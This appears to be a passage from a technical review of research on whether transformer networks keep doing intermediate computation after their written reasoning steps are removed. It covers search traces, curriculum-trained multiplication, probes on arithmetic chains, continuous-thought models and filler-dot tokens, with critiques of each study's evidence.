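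The title overstates these results, since Gandhi and colleagues' model did learn to write useful Countdown searches. They trained it from scratch on half a million traces that list the remaining numbers at every step, and a Countdown branch ends in a simple comparison with the target. Patel fine-tuned a small set of added weights, with one training run per setting, on a task where every verdict depends on several equations. He had partial success on a puzzle about 8-bit rules. Traces he had written himself left the model at about 5 per cent accuracy, because they named the rule without showing how to find it, but training on the model's own successful searches raised accuracy from 52.6 to 67.8 per cent. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a related method for failed searches, which adds steps from an optimal solution to the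 model's own unsuccessful attempts so that the training text stays close to what the model would write.

### Work that the trace leaves out

Qin and colleagues claim that writing every step keeps a network from learning to do steps internally, so leaving some out should help. They tested this by training another Countdown model on traces without the last step of the search. In the example, such a trace would reach 2 and 31 and turn back without writing 33, 29 or 62. The new model performed about as well as the direct model, and so better than the one trained on full traces.

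The network can evidently check the last move of a branch within a few passes. It is less clear whether training on full traces had made the network less likely to do so. A shorter trace also fits more branches into the same number of tokens, which would raise accuracy even if the model trained on full traces could make the same check. Asking that model whether the target is still reachable from a pair such as 2 and 31 would distinguish between the two explanations.

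In *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, Shah and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to solve Sudoku by writing only the moves, each a cell and its digit, in the order a solver found them. The text never lists which digits are still possible in an empty cell. For example, if a cell's row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column 5 and 6, and its box 7, then 8 and 9 remain. Shah and colleagues could still read these candidate sets from the model itself. The model performed about as well as a network designed for Sudoku.

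Computing the sets of possible values helps the network predict the order of the moves. A solver fills a cell once it has ruled out all the other digits, so the next move in the text depends on how far elimination has progressed across the board. In Phua and colleagues' set-up, by contrast, the program writes out the possible values, so the transformer doesn't need to derive them.

A candidate set represents alternatives, but the network can rule out a digit by checking the row, column and box, without trying the digit and following the consequences. This is closer to stepwise computation than to internal search. The network would need full search for puzzles that elimination alone can't solve, where the solver has to guess. To test whether the sets determine the next move, one could remove 8 from the set for a cell whose candidates are 8 and 9, and see whether the network then fills in 9.

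### What should survive without the trace

If asked for the solution alone, the Stream of Search model could probably still rank moves by an estimate of how promising they are. But in the example, a one-move estimate leads to 2, 9 and 40, and the model could no longer backtrack from there. Its accuracy should drop sharply, perhaps below that of the model trained on optimal solutions.

Qin and colleagues' results with shortened traces suggest that more of the search might survive inside the network if training removed the steps one at a time, as later experiments with multiplication do. But the difficulty would rise steeply, because checking the last move means considering up to 4 outcomes, the last two moves up to 48, and all three up to 1,152. A network that compares the outcomes should therefore cope with the first removal and struggle with the third. If its accuracy hardly changes, it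 is more likely using learned cues than searching.

Phua and colleagues came close to running this experiment on their model with ordinary attention when they deleted earlier steps, and its performance collapsed. The masked model would do well as long as something supplied the current state. Given only the formula, it should fail too, because the program had been working out the consequences of each choice for it.

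Nwadike and colleagues' probes might still work without the trace, particularly if they partly detect how hard a puzzle is. Their success would then be poor evidence that search had persisted. Removing the trace could hardly lower the cryptarithm models' accuracy, since their written verdicts already did not follow from the evidence. Even a network that answered cryptarithms without a trace might not be searching. The team that won the competition from which Patel took his tasks had its model memorize 4,205 patterns of repeated symbols and the solutions that fit each one, so the model only had to write a short check.

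The Sudoku model's candidate sets are the most likely to persist, because the network already computes them without writing them out. But the model still writes its moves, and each new digit narrows the candidate sets for the next one. If it had to give the digit for a cell it normally fills late immediately, it would have to do the whole chain of eliminations in a single pass, and its accuracy should fall as the number of eliminations grows.

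## Multiplication after the written steps are removed

Multiplication is the best-studied task in which training removes a model's written steps in order, a few at a time, until the model writes only the answer. By contrast, Su and colleagues dropped Dualformer's traces at random, and the puzzle models kept theirs to the end. A two-layer network learned to multiply four-digit numbers through gradual removal, and researchers have partly worked out what it computes. Its training text contained a chain of thought (intermediate steps before the answer) but no search trace, because long multiplication has no options to try and reject.

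### Removing the steps from the left

The idea goes back to a more complicated method in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023), which used three networks. A teacher wrote out its working, a student answered from a selection of the teacher's hidden states, and an emulator predicted those states from the problem alone. At test time the emulator replaced the teacher, so the system wrote only the answer. With the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, an early language model, the system solved 97 per cent of four-digit problems but only 10 per cent of five-digit ones. With the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, it solved 96 per cent of both. In the last stage of training, the student and the emulator learned together from answers alone, and the researchers noted that the system's reasoning could then differ from the teacher's.

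Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, used a curriculum to train a single network. The network first learns to write out the full working. They then remove tokens from the start of the working, one after another, while training the network to produce what remains. Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360. All numbers are written with the ones digit first because carries move from the ones digit to the higher digits.

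| Stage | Working the network still writes | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | (nothing) | 8 0 4 |

The number of deleted tokens at training step t is

$$s(t) = \left\lfloor \Delta\,\frac{t}{T} \right\rfloor$$

where T is the number of steps in an epoch (one pass through the training data) and Δ is the number of tokens to delete per epoch, here eight. Four-digit problems have 46 tokens of working, which are gone after six epochs. Nine-digit problems have 246 and take 31.

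Each deletion changes the task abruptly, which can ruin the training. To reduce this risk, Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the program that adjusts the weights, after every deletion, because it scales its adjustments by a record of past gradients that no longer fits the new task. They also delete a few extra tokens at random in about 2 per cent of cases, so the network trains on some examples of the next stage before that stage begins. On seven-digit problems, accuracy briefly fell to zero even with both measures, but it recovered. When either measure was removed, accuracy did not fully recover. Training also failed when 16 tokens were deleted per epoch. On nine-digit problems, one run succeeded and another that differed only in its random seed failed.

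Deleting the steps from the right worked much worse than deleting them from the left. Deng and colleagues suspect this is because the last steps depend on the earlier ones, and if the last steps are deleted first, the network has only the few positions between the remaining text and the answer to compute them. It can spread the computation of the first steps over the whole input when those are deleted instead.

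The table gives the percentage of correct products for GPT-2 Small under each kind of training.

| Digits in each number | Answers only | Distillation (2023) | Steps removed | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 7 | 0 | – | 95 | 100 |
| 9 | 0 | – | 99 | 100 |

A twelve-layer network cannot carry out 246 tokens of dependent steps one after another in a single pass. It gets a new pass for each digit of the answer, but it must still have learned a more compact way to do the calculation, at least for nine-digit numbers.

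### A two-layer network and its control

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for that method in the smallest network on which the curriculum worked. The network has two layers with four attention heads each and was trained from scratch on 80,800 four-digit problems. After 13 epochs it solved all 1,000 test problems.

The matched control had the same architecture and the same problems but saw only the answers. It got about 1 per cent of the products right, and training for 60 epochs instead of 13 made no difference. It did get about 81 per cent of the individual digits right, so a typical product had one or two wrong digits. A control with 12 layers and eight heads did no better. (GPT-2 Small's 29 per cent came from a model already trained on text, with ten times as many problems.)

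### The running value

Write the digits of the two numbers as a₀, a₁, a₂ … and b₀, b₁, b₂ …, starting with the ones. The product aᵢbⱼ belongs in column i + j of the result. For each column k, the running value is the sum of the column's digit products plus the carry from the column before:

$$\hat c_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor$$

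The answer digit cₖ is the last digit of the running value, and the carry rₖ is the rest of it. For 12 × 34 this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running value | Answer digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| tens | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| hundreds | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer digits, read from the bottom, are 408.

Each answer digit depends on every digit product in its own column and in all lower columns, so the thousands digit in a four-digit problem depends on ten products. Bai and colleagues call these long-range dependencies because the digits involved are spread over the whole input.

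A network that has all the digit products can compute any running value in one step, without passing the carry from column to column. The running value is a weighted sum of the digit products in that column and the lower ones, rounded down, with each column counting a tenth as much as the one above it. For the hundreds column of 12 × 34, the sum is 3 + 10/10 + 8/100 = 4.08, which rounds down to 4.

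### Swapping digits and probing for the running value

Bai and colleagues first replaced single input digits at random and measured how much the scores for each answer digit changed, using 1,000 problems for each combination. In the network trained with the curriculum, the answer digits depended on the input digits that should affect them, as they must in any network that always gets the product right. In the control, the middle answer digits did not depend properly on the lower input digits. This second result is more useful because it shows where the control fails.

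Next they trained linear probes to read the running value from the second layer, between its attention heads and its MLP. The probes made far smaller errors on the curriculum network than on the control.

The running values can't be left over from writing the steps, because the steps in this training text contain no column totals. But the running value is almost a plain weighted sum of digit products, so a linear probe could add the products itself if the network stored them separately. The probe therefore shows that the second layer has the information needed to compute the running value, and perhaps that it has already computed it.

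### Storing and fetching digit products

The attention patterns suggest where the ingredients come from. In the first layer, from the second number onwards, each head attends to only two digits at a time, usually one from each number. The hidden state at that position can then store their product. Heads in the second layer later attend to the positions that hold the products for the current answer digit. Averaged over 1,000 problems, the pattern for the hundreds digit looks like this:

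| Position that the second layer reads | Digit pairs stored there by the first layer |
|---|---|
| ones digit of the second number | a₂ and b₀ |
| hundreds digit of the second number | a₁ and b₁, a₀ and b₂ |
| ones digit of the answer | a₁ and b₀, a₀ and b₁ |

These are all the products in the hundreds and tens columns. Bai and colleagues could not trace a₀b₀ as clearly, but it contributes only a hundredth of its value here. They report that the patterns for the other answer digits form similar trees.

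A two-layer network cannot pass a finished running value to the next position, because the second layer computes that value and the second layer at the next position can read only the first layer's outputs. The network must therefore recompute each running value from the stored products, possibly with some help from the answer digits it has already written, so it may never carry the way a person does.

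The evidence about the mechanism is all observational. An attention pattern shows where a head takes information from, but not what the network does with it. Bai and colleagues describe their analysis as partial, and they did not patch any activations. One could test their account by replacing a stored product with one from a different problem. If the state stores a₁b₁ and the new product is larger by 6, the running value for the hundreds should rise by 6. The higher columns should change only through the carry and any other computation that uses that state.

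### How the network represents digits

A first-layer head that attends to two digits outputs a weighted average of two vectors:

$$\text{output} = \alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j + \epsilon$$

Here Aᵢ and Bⱼ are the head's vectors for the two digits, α is the share of attention on the first, and ε is a small remainder. The set of all such combinations is a Minkowski sum, formed by adding every vector in one set to every vector in another. Bai and colleagues plotted the outputs and found a cluster for each value of one digit, with a smaller copy of the same arrangement inside each cluster for the other digit. The addition produces a distinct point for each pair of digits, from which a later part of the network can derive the product.

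In the final layer, the ten digits lie on the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, and a digit's position on its pentagon depends on its remainder after division by 5. Together, these two properties identify the digit. For example, 7 is the only odd digit that leaves a remainder of 2. This circular arrangement suits the last step, which keeps only the remainder of the running value after division by 10. The control showed no visible pattern.

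Bai and colleagues fitted a set of waves over the ten digits, which explained a median of 99 per cent of the variance in the final hidden states and 84 per cent in the input embeddings. The 84 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the set's five waves besides the constant would explain about 56 per cent of the variance of ten random numbers.

### Rows in the text, columns in the network

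The training text multiplies the whole first number by one digit of the second at a time. For 8331 × 5015, Bai and colleagues' format corresponds to these steps, with the sum so far in brackets:

41,655 + 83,310 (124,965) + 0 (124,965) + 41,655,000

The running values for the same problem, from the ones upwards, are 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. Their last digits, read in reverse, give the answer, 41,779,965. The 49 in the thousands column never appears in the written steps, because they go row by row while the network works by column. A network that replayed its written steps would first compute the whole of 41,655, then 83,310, then their sum. The attention patterns instead show the network collecting products of single digits from different rows.

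The exact order of the written steps may matter little. Deng and colleagues also tried a format that adds the rows in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on until one total remains. The nine-digit network still reached 95 per cent accuracy.

The control's training gives a clue to how the written steps helped, even though the network didn't keep their method. The control learned the ones, the tens and the highest digit almost at once, and later the hundreds, but never the four digits in between. Those four were then the only source of error, so all the training signal came from them, yet the control still made no progress. Bai and colleagues conclude that it was stuck in a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves, and that it lacked the dependencies it needed.

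They then supplied those dependencies in another way. They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict the running value for every answer digit. The training minimized the usual error on the answer plus a weighted auxiliary loss, the mean squared error of these predictions:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{running value}}$$

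With this addition, a two-layer network reached 99 per cent without any chain of thought. Its first layer also paired the right digits, but one head in its second layer attended to all the necessary digits at once, which no head in the curriculum network did.

The auxiliary loss still tells the network which intermediate value to compute. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, gave no such help and changed only the spacing. They trained six-layer transformers on a million four-digit problems, giving them only the answers. Three networks trained with a space between the digits solved 89, 80 and 78 per cent of problems, while the one trained without spaces solved 1 per cent. They suggest that a space gives the network a position where it can prepare the next digit without also representing the previous one. According to Deng and colleagues, Shen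 and others had already taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing shorter and longer problems.

So the written steps were one of several ways to get the network past the point where ordinary training stalls.

Satariyan and colleagues also ran an intervention of a kind that Bai and colleagues' study lacks. They took two problems with the same, or nearly the same, sum of digit products in the thousands column but different carries into it, and copied the hidden state at the space before the thousands digit from one problem to the other. The digit changed to the one implied by the new carry in 46 per cent of cases after the third layer, 67 per cent after the fourth and 84 per cent after the fifth. Because the column sums match, the copied state could contain either the carry alone or the whole running value. The network writes neither of these intermediate values. The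 result is less clear for the next column, where the same intervention after the fifth layer succeeded in only 15 per cent of cases. There the network seems to assemble the carry at a neighbouring position first.

Whether the dependencies are long also depends on how the digits are laid out. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) arranged the digit products of two binary numbers in a grid, so that every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned the rule from numbers of two to six digits and then multiplied every tested pair correctly, up to 4,096 digits. Wei concludes that multiplication is not inherently a long-range problem. But this network was shown the correct next grid at every step during training, and it repeats its rule about once per digit, so it gets at least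 as much help with the steps as a chain of thought would give. A transformer using the same grid also learned the single step perfectly but failed when it had to repeat that step on larger grids.

### Do the steps always survive?

After the same curriculum, a network may retain very little that resembles a step. *Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applied it to counters that add as many as 25 numbers and keep only the remainder after division by some n. Transformers failed when trained on answers alone but succeeded with written intermediate states. After the curriculum, four-layer networks often gave perfect answers without writing intermediate states, and so did some single-layer networks. At about the same number of parameters, wider networks did better than deeper ones, and networks with 25 layers (one per addition) did poorly.

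If the network carried out the removed steps one layer at a time, one would expect the opposite. A counter allows a shortcut, because a network can add up all the numbers at once and take the remainder at the end. The shortcut was also less reliable. On sequences with unusual totals, accuracy fell as training removed more of the steps, whereas networks that wrote every step lost little accuracy.

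In a different architecture, the steps do stay in order. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies parity, the task of determining whether a secret selection of input bits contains an odd number of ones. The written steps combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. The curriculum removes one level of the tree at a time. In a four-layer network with 16 secret bits, each layer ended up computing one level, but the researchers had fixed in advance which layer could update which level and kept a blank position for every deleted step. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can also learn parity through step-by-step deletion. It ends up adding all the secret bits in a single sum and applying a fixed function that tells odd from even. What remains of the steps therefore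 depends on the architecture as well as the curriculum.

Multiplication lies between these two cases. The two-layer network has too few layers to compute eight carries one after another, but it still appears to compute the digit products first, then the running value, then the answer digit. Calculations in which every step needs the previous result are a harder test, and other researchers have used probes to look for such chains.

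### Why this is not search

Multiplication is the clearest case of stepwise computation that persists without the written steps. The network writes only the answer and is always right, while a control with the same architecture and data almost always fails. The successful network's intermediate values are neither part of the answer nor copied from the training text. For Dualformer's fast mode, the only evidence is its scores. The weak point in the multiplication case is that the best causal evidence comes from Satariyan and colleagues' networks, which never saw written steps.

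All sixteen digit products of a four-digit problem go into the answer, so none of these intermediate values is an alternative to another. The network doesn't need to evaluate which product is more promising or abandon any as a dead end.

The reverse problem, finding two two-digit numbers whose product is 408, would require choosing among candidates. One can try 10 and 11, which fail, and then 12, which works because 12 × 34 = 408. Someone could train a network on these written trials and then remove them from the left in the same way. To answer without writing, the network would have to compare several candidates in its activations or rely on cues, such as the fact that the last digits must multiply to a number ending in 8.

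## Probing for the missing steps in arithmetic

The multiplication networks could add up a whole column of digit products at once. Other researchers have looked for missing steps in simpler problems, where each line uses the result of the previous line and the experimenter knows the correct value for each step.

### Two models that answer at once

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, gave two language models problems like this one and had them state A immediately:

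E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1

The values are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. Yu counts the given value as a step, so this is a five-step problem with four calculations. One model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with 80 layers, prompted to answer directly. The other was a 32-layer Mistral-7B that Deng and colleagues had trained on school mathematics with their internalization curriculum, which gradually removes the written steps.

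Yu trained a linear classifier for each layer and each step to predict the step's value from that layer's hidden state at the last prompt token. All values lay between 0 and 19, so guessing would be right 5 per cent of the time. Yu trained each classifier on 1,600 problems and tested it on another 400.

In Qwen's later layers, the probes could read the first and last values but hardly any in between, particularly in longer problems. In Mistral, the values became readable one after another, in the order of the calculation, and at later layers as the problems got longer. The readability of the second value began to rise sharply at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step ones. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values had still not become readable by the last layer.

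The table shows how often each model gave the right answer, including on two rewritten versions of the problems.

| Model | Steps | Original (%) | Equations in reverse order (%) | All numbers divided by 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, trained | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral, trained | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral, trained | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, prompted | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
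| Qwen, prompted | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, prompted | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

Mistral solved 4.8 per cent of five-step problems, which is no better than guessing and is consistent with its missing intermediate values. But Qwen solved far more problems than Mistral at every length, even though its intermediate values were barely detectable, so a model can evidently perform well without readable steps.

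### Running out of layers

Mistral's results are consistent with the idea that a network's depth limits how many operations can depend on one another within a pass. An experiment by Biran and others, described by Pan and colleagues, points to the same limit. On questions that require two facts, language models often worked out the first fact in a layer too late for the remaining layers to use it. Copying the hidden state from that late layer into an earlier one, which in effect lets the network use those layers again, could correct such errors.

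The limit near five steps applies to this particular Mistral model. Its second value began to rise only after well over half of its layers, and a network that started earlier could fit in more steps. Depth may not be the only constraint. According to Pan and colleagues, Yao and others found that the amount of training data needed to learn k hidden steps grows exponentially with k, though a curriculum can reduce that amount considerably.

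### Adding up the numbers in any order

Every equation in Yu's problems adds a number to the previous value or subtracts one from it. The answer is therefore 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1, and a network can total these numbers without representing C. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) included equations such as b = 3 − a, where this shortcut fails because the variable itself is subtracted. They trained 12-layer networks from scratch on chains of up to five steps, and kept only the remainder of each result after division by 23.

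One network always received the equations in the order of the calculation. It solved every test problem of up to five steps, 99 per cent of those with six and almost 90 per cent of those with seven. To test what it passes between equations, Lin and colleagues changed numbers in the first two equations and patched the resulting hidden states into the original run. When the change altered the result of the second equation, the effect persisted through the later equations. When the new numbers gave the same result, the effect faded from the third equation on. The network therefore computes step by step, using the intermediate result in later equations. It also failed completely when each position could attend only to its own equation, and recovered rapidly once each position could also attend to the previous one.

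A second network trained on the same kind of equations in shuffled order, and it solved only about 40 per cent of five-step problems. Its accuracy on them was 92 per cent when no equation subtracted a variable, 20 per cent when one did and 4 per cent when two did, which is about what guessing among 23 values gives. The order of the equations in the test made little difference. (The survey by Pan and colleagues, cited earlier, puts the collapse down to shuffled test problems, but it was shuffling in training that led to the shortcut.)

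Lin and colleagues conclude that unwritten reasoning depends on fixed patterns. They apply this even to their first network, because the variable it needs always comes from the previous equation, so it never has to look one up by name. Its skill is indeed narrow, but it does calculate the intermediate values.

They found the same weakness in four large language models from 2024, including the Qwen model that Yu had probed. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 30 when two equations subtracted a variable, and it did better on nine-step problems without such equations. Qwen may therefore have solved Yu's problems by adding up the numbers, which would explain the missing values. But adding them up should work equally well in reverse order, and reversing the equations cut Qwen's accuracy on five-step problems from 65.2 to 14.9 per cent. Qwen may instead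 work out each value while reading the equation, so that it only has to retrieve the result at the last token. Reversing the equations prevents this, because the starting value then comes last. Yu probed only the last token, so we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

### What a good probing result needs

Yu's probes show what is readable at one position, and three additions would make them much stronger evidence about the calculation.

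The first is a control task. In Yu's problems, the first two values form 400 possible pairs, so each pair appears about four times among the 1,600 training problems, and the classifier might memorize the answer for each pair. Training it instead on an arbitrary number from 0 to 19 assigned to each pair would show how well it can do by memorization alone.

An untrained network of the same design would provide a baseline. Random weights still mix the numbers in the prompt into the last hidden state, and a linear classifier might recover the starting value from the mixture or even add a few numbers. Yu's reversed problems help a little, because they contain the same numbers and the probes on Mistral could recover only the starting value. Probing Mistral before the curriculum would also help, since Qwen differs from the trained model in size and in most of its training.

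The most important addition is an experiment that changes the network's representation of the decoded value. In the example, C is 5 and the answer is 9. If an experimenter changes only the representation of C, from 5 to 7, a network that uses C should answer 11. Without this test, the orderly sequence of values in Mistral could still be a by-product of training on written steps.

### Replacing written steps with six vectors

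Continuous thoughts give a network extra passes without any text. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, trained one model on two versions of each problem. In the teacher version, it reads the question and learns to write the steps and the answer. In the student version, it generates six continuous thoughts after the question and then writes the answer. The training minimizes

$$\mathcal L = \alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{teacher}} + \beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{student}} + \frac{\gamma}{M}\sum_{\ell=1}^{M}\left|h^{\ell}_{\text{teacher}} - h^{\ell}_{\text{student}}\right|$$

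The first two terms are the usual errors on the text in each version. The third compares the hidden states at one token, the colon in "The answer is:", across all M layers, and adjusts only the student's. Shen and colleagues left the last step out of the teacher's text because the model could otherwise copy the answer from it, and the hidden state at the colon would then reflect little of the reasoning.

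On GSM8k, a collection of school mathematics problems, GPT-2 Small scored 43.7 per cent with CODI, compared with 44.1 per cent when it wrote the steps and 19.1 per cent after training on answers alone. The internalization curriculum had reached 30.1 per cent. The gap between CODI and written steps was wider with the larger Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 55.6 per cent with CODI and 61.6 per cent with written steps.

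No term in the formula compares the thoughts themselves with the written steps. The model can use the six vectors in any way that produces the right hidden state at the colon, so we have to analyze the model's internals to find out whether the vectors contain steps.

### Which values appear in the thoughts

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, carried out such an analysis on a three-layer CODI model. Each problem starts with s₁ = x₁ and repeats the step

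$$s_t = s_{t-1}\,x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

where "mod 50" keeps the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, the intermediate value s₂ is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which leaves 5, and the answer s₃ is 5 × 4 + 1 = 21.

Liang and Pan used linear probes and the logit lens, which applies the network's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which token it would produce. In problems of this length, s₂ was readable at all six thoughts. The last input, x₃, was not readable at any of them but was readable at the position just before the answer. When they gave the network a wrong x₃ and patched in hidden states from the correct run, patching the thoughts never restored the answer, while patching the position before the answer could restore it every time. The network therefore does the second multiplication at that position, outside the thoughts.

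Next, they took pairs of problems with the same x₃ but different s₂ and copied the hidden state at one position from the second problem into the first. In a separate test, they blocked the answer position from reading the thoughts and the markers around them, except for one position at a time.

| Position | Answer switches to the second problem's (%) | Accuracy when only this position is readable (%) |
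|---|---|---|
| start marker | 90.1 | 4.9 |
| thought 1 | 80.1 | 87 |
| thought 2 | 71.5 | 97 |
| thought 5 | 0.5 | 47 |
| thought 6 | 0 | 28 |

The swap at the start marker works so well because the network has already computed s₂ there, before the first thought, and everything that follows builds on it. The thoughts mostly hold this value until the answer position reads it. A probe would read s₂ about equally well from all six thoughts, but a swap at the sixth has no effect because the earlier thoughts still contain the original value. The final column shows that the copy at the sixth thought carries some usable information, though the network doesn't normally need it.

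With three multiplications, the network usually formed both intermediate values, s₂ in the early thoughts and s₃ near the end marker. With four or more, it skipped most of the chain. Only the last intermediate value was reliably readable, though the one before it could sometimes be read too. This was still true for chains of 31 multiplications. Varying the number of thoughts from one to twenty didn't make the network form more of the intermediate values.

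### Why the early values can disappear

Liang and Pan attribute the skipped values to the arithmetic. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 gives the same result for 3, 8 and 13, so the step loses information about the starting value. Multiplying by 10 and adding 1, then multiplying by 5 and adding 1, always gives 6, so a network can often get the answer from the last few inputs alone. When the modulus is prime, no step loses information, and the answer depends on every input.

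They tested this on networks that differed only in modulus. The table shows accuracy on chains of up to 31 multiplications. The second column comes from their formula for how often a multiplier shares a factor with the modulus.

| Modulus | Steps that lose information (%) | Steps written out (%) | CODI (%) | Answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 100.0 | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 90.9 | 8.3 | 2.1 |
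| 46 | 51 | 93.6 | 16.7 | 5.9 |
| 49 | 13 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 8.5 |
| 50 | 59 | 100.0 | 44.0 | 25.8 |
| 48 | 66 | 100.0 | 91.1 | 45.6 |

CODI did badly wherever the answer depends on the earlier steps, and with prime moduli even the last intermediate value was no longer readable. The low score for modulus 46 also fits the explanation. Nearly all of its lossy steps discard only whether the value was odd or even, and repeating them discards nothing more, so the problem stays almost as hard as with a prime modulus. A further test that replaced multiplication with lookup tables showed the same pattern.

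The probe results at modulus 50 may make the network look somewhat better than it is. Liang and Pan trained the probes only on problems the network had solved, and on long chains these are probably the ones in which the history had dropped out early.

The network trained on answers alone makes it harder to credit the traces for the intermediate values. With three layers, it formed the whole sequence of these values at the input positions without ever seeing a written step, although this pattern disappeared in a network with five layers. CODI lost its late values when the researchers removed both the teacher version and the comparison of hidden states, but not when they removed the comparison alone. Training on written steps therefore shaped what CODI computes, and on long chains it produced a shorter calculation than the one in the text.

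### Pairs of numbers behind a row of dots

Unlike these calculations, the 3SUM problem involves a choice between options. The task is to determine whether any three items in a list add up to zero. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) uses a version in which each item is a row of digits, and the three digits in each position must sum to zero modulo 10. For the list A = 05, B = 75, C = 22, D = 13, the answer is yes, because the digits of B, C and D sum to 10 in both positions.

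The written trace lists the sum of each pair in order (70, 27, 18, 97, 88, 35 in the example), but if a third item completes the pair, that item replaces the sum. For 12 items, the trace covers 66 pairs instead of 220 triples. Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on examples of which half had this trace and half had a row of dots in its place. At test time, they gave the model only dots in place of the trace.

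The network with dots solved every problem with 12 three-digit items. A network that had to answer immediately reached 66 per cent, close to guessing, even though it trained for five times as long. Both could learn the task on lists of 6 items.

Like the irrelevant maze traces, the dots can serve only as extra workspace. Pfau and colleagues describe how the network could use it. In one layer, each dot attends to two items and adds them. In the next layer, each dot checks whether a third item completes the triple. The answer position then checks whether any dot has a match.

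To check that the dots hold relevant results, they froze the network, retrained only its last attention layer and gave it only some of the dots. Accuracy rose as they gave it more, reaching 98 per cent with 60 per cent of the dots. Because the retrained layer might compute some of the results itself, they repeated the procedure with a network trained on an easier version of the task that needs no dots. For that network, 2 per cent of the dots were enough for a perfect score.

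This is closer to search than anything in the arithmetic chains, because the network tests each candidate pair and the results determine its answer. If the network works as described, it meets the minimal definition of search, as set-merging does, and it too performs an exhaustive check with a yes-or-no result. The evidence is indirect, though, because nobody has shown which pair a given dot represents. One could test the mechanism by copying the hidden state of a matching pair's dot into a problem that has no solution and seeing whether the answer changes to yes.

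A network trained only on dots scored about 71 per cent on lists of 14, no better than one that answered immediately, so the hidden computation had to be learned from written traces. Pfau and colleagues also tried a more selective kind of trace, which adds up the first digits of three items and goes on to the other digits only if that sum is zero. Eight of nine networks trained on these traces gained nothing from the dots, and the ninth barely used them. So networks learned to use the dots for an exhaustive enumeration, whose parts don't depend on each other, but not for a procedure that uses each result to decide what to do next.

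### Recovering the hidden tokens

Bharadwaj (2024) applied the logit lens to a network of the same design in *Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In the first two of its four layers, the most likely tokens at the dots were mostly numbers from the trace. The dot token began to rank first in layer 3 and ranked first at most dots in layer 4, where the numbers often ranked second. Bharadwaj made the network write out steps again by always choosing the most likely token other than a dot, and concluded that the network reasons in the early layers and then overwrites the result.

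A simpler explanation is that the network had learned two formats. Half the training examples had written steps in these positions, so the second most likely token may just be what the network would write in the other format. Each recovered token also goes back into the text, which turns the rest of the response into an ordinary written trace. The lists had only 7 items and the traces were of the selective kind, so this network probably didn't need the dots. Bharadwaj ran no intervention that could show which explanation is correct.

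*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) provides such an intervention for two large language models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which had no special training with dots. Adding dots or similar filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31 to 61 per cent. For questions such as the sum of two elements' atomic numbers, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the logit lens usually showed both numbers but not the sum.

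They then took two questions that differed in a single number and copied the stored attention data for all the dots from the first into the second. This raised the first question's answer by 70 places in the model's ranking of possible tokens. Copying only the 12 positions where the number was readable raised it by 65 places, and copying the other 41 raised it by 12. The decoded number therefore affects the output, but it seldom replaces the answer. In the equation problems, the model gave the first question's answer in 6.4 per cent of cases.

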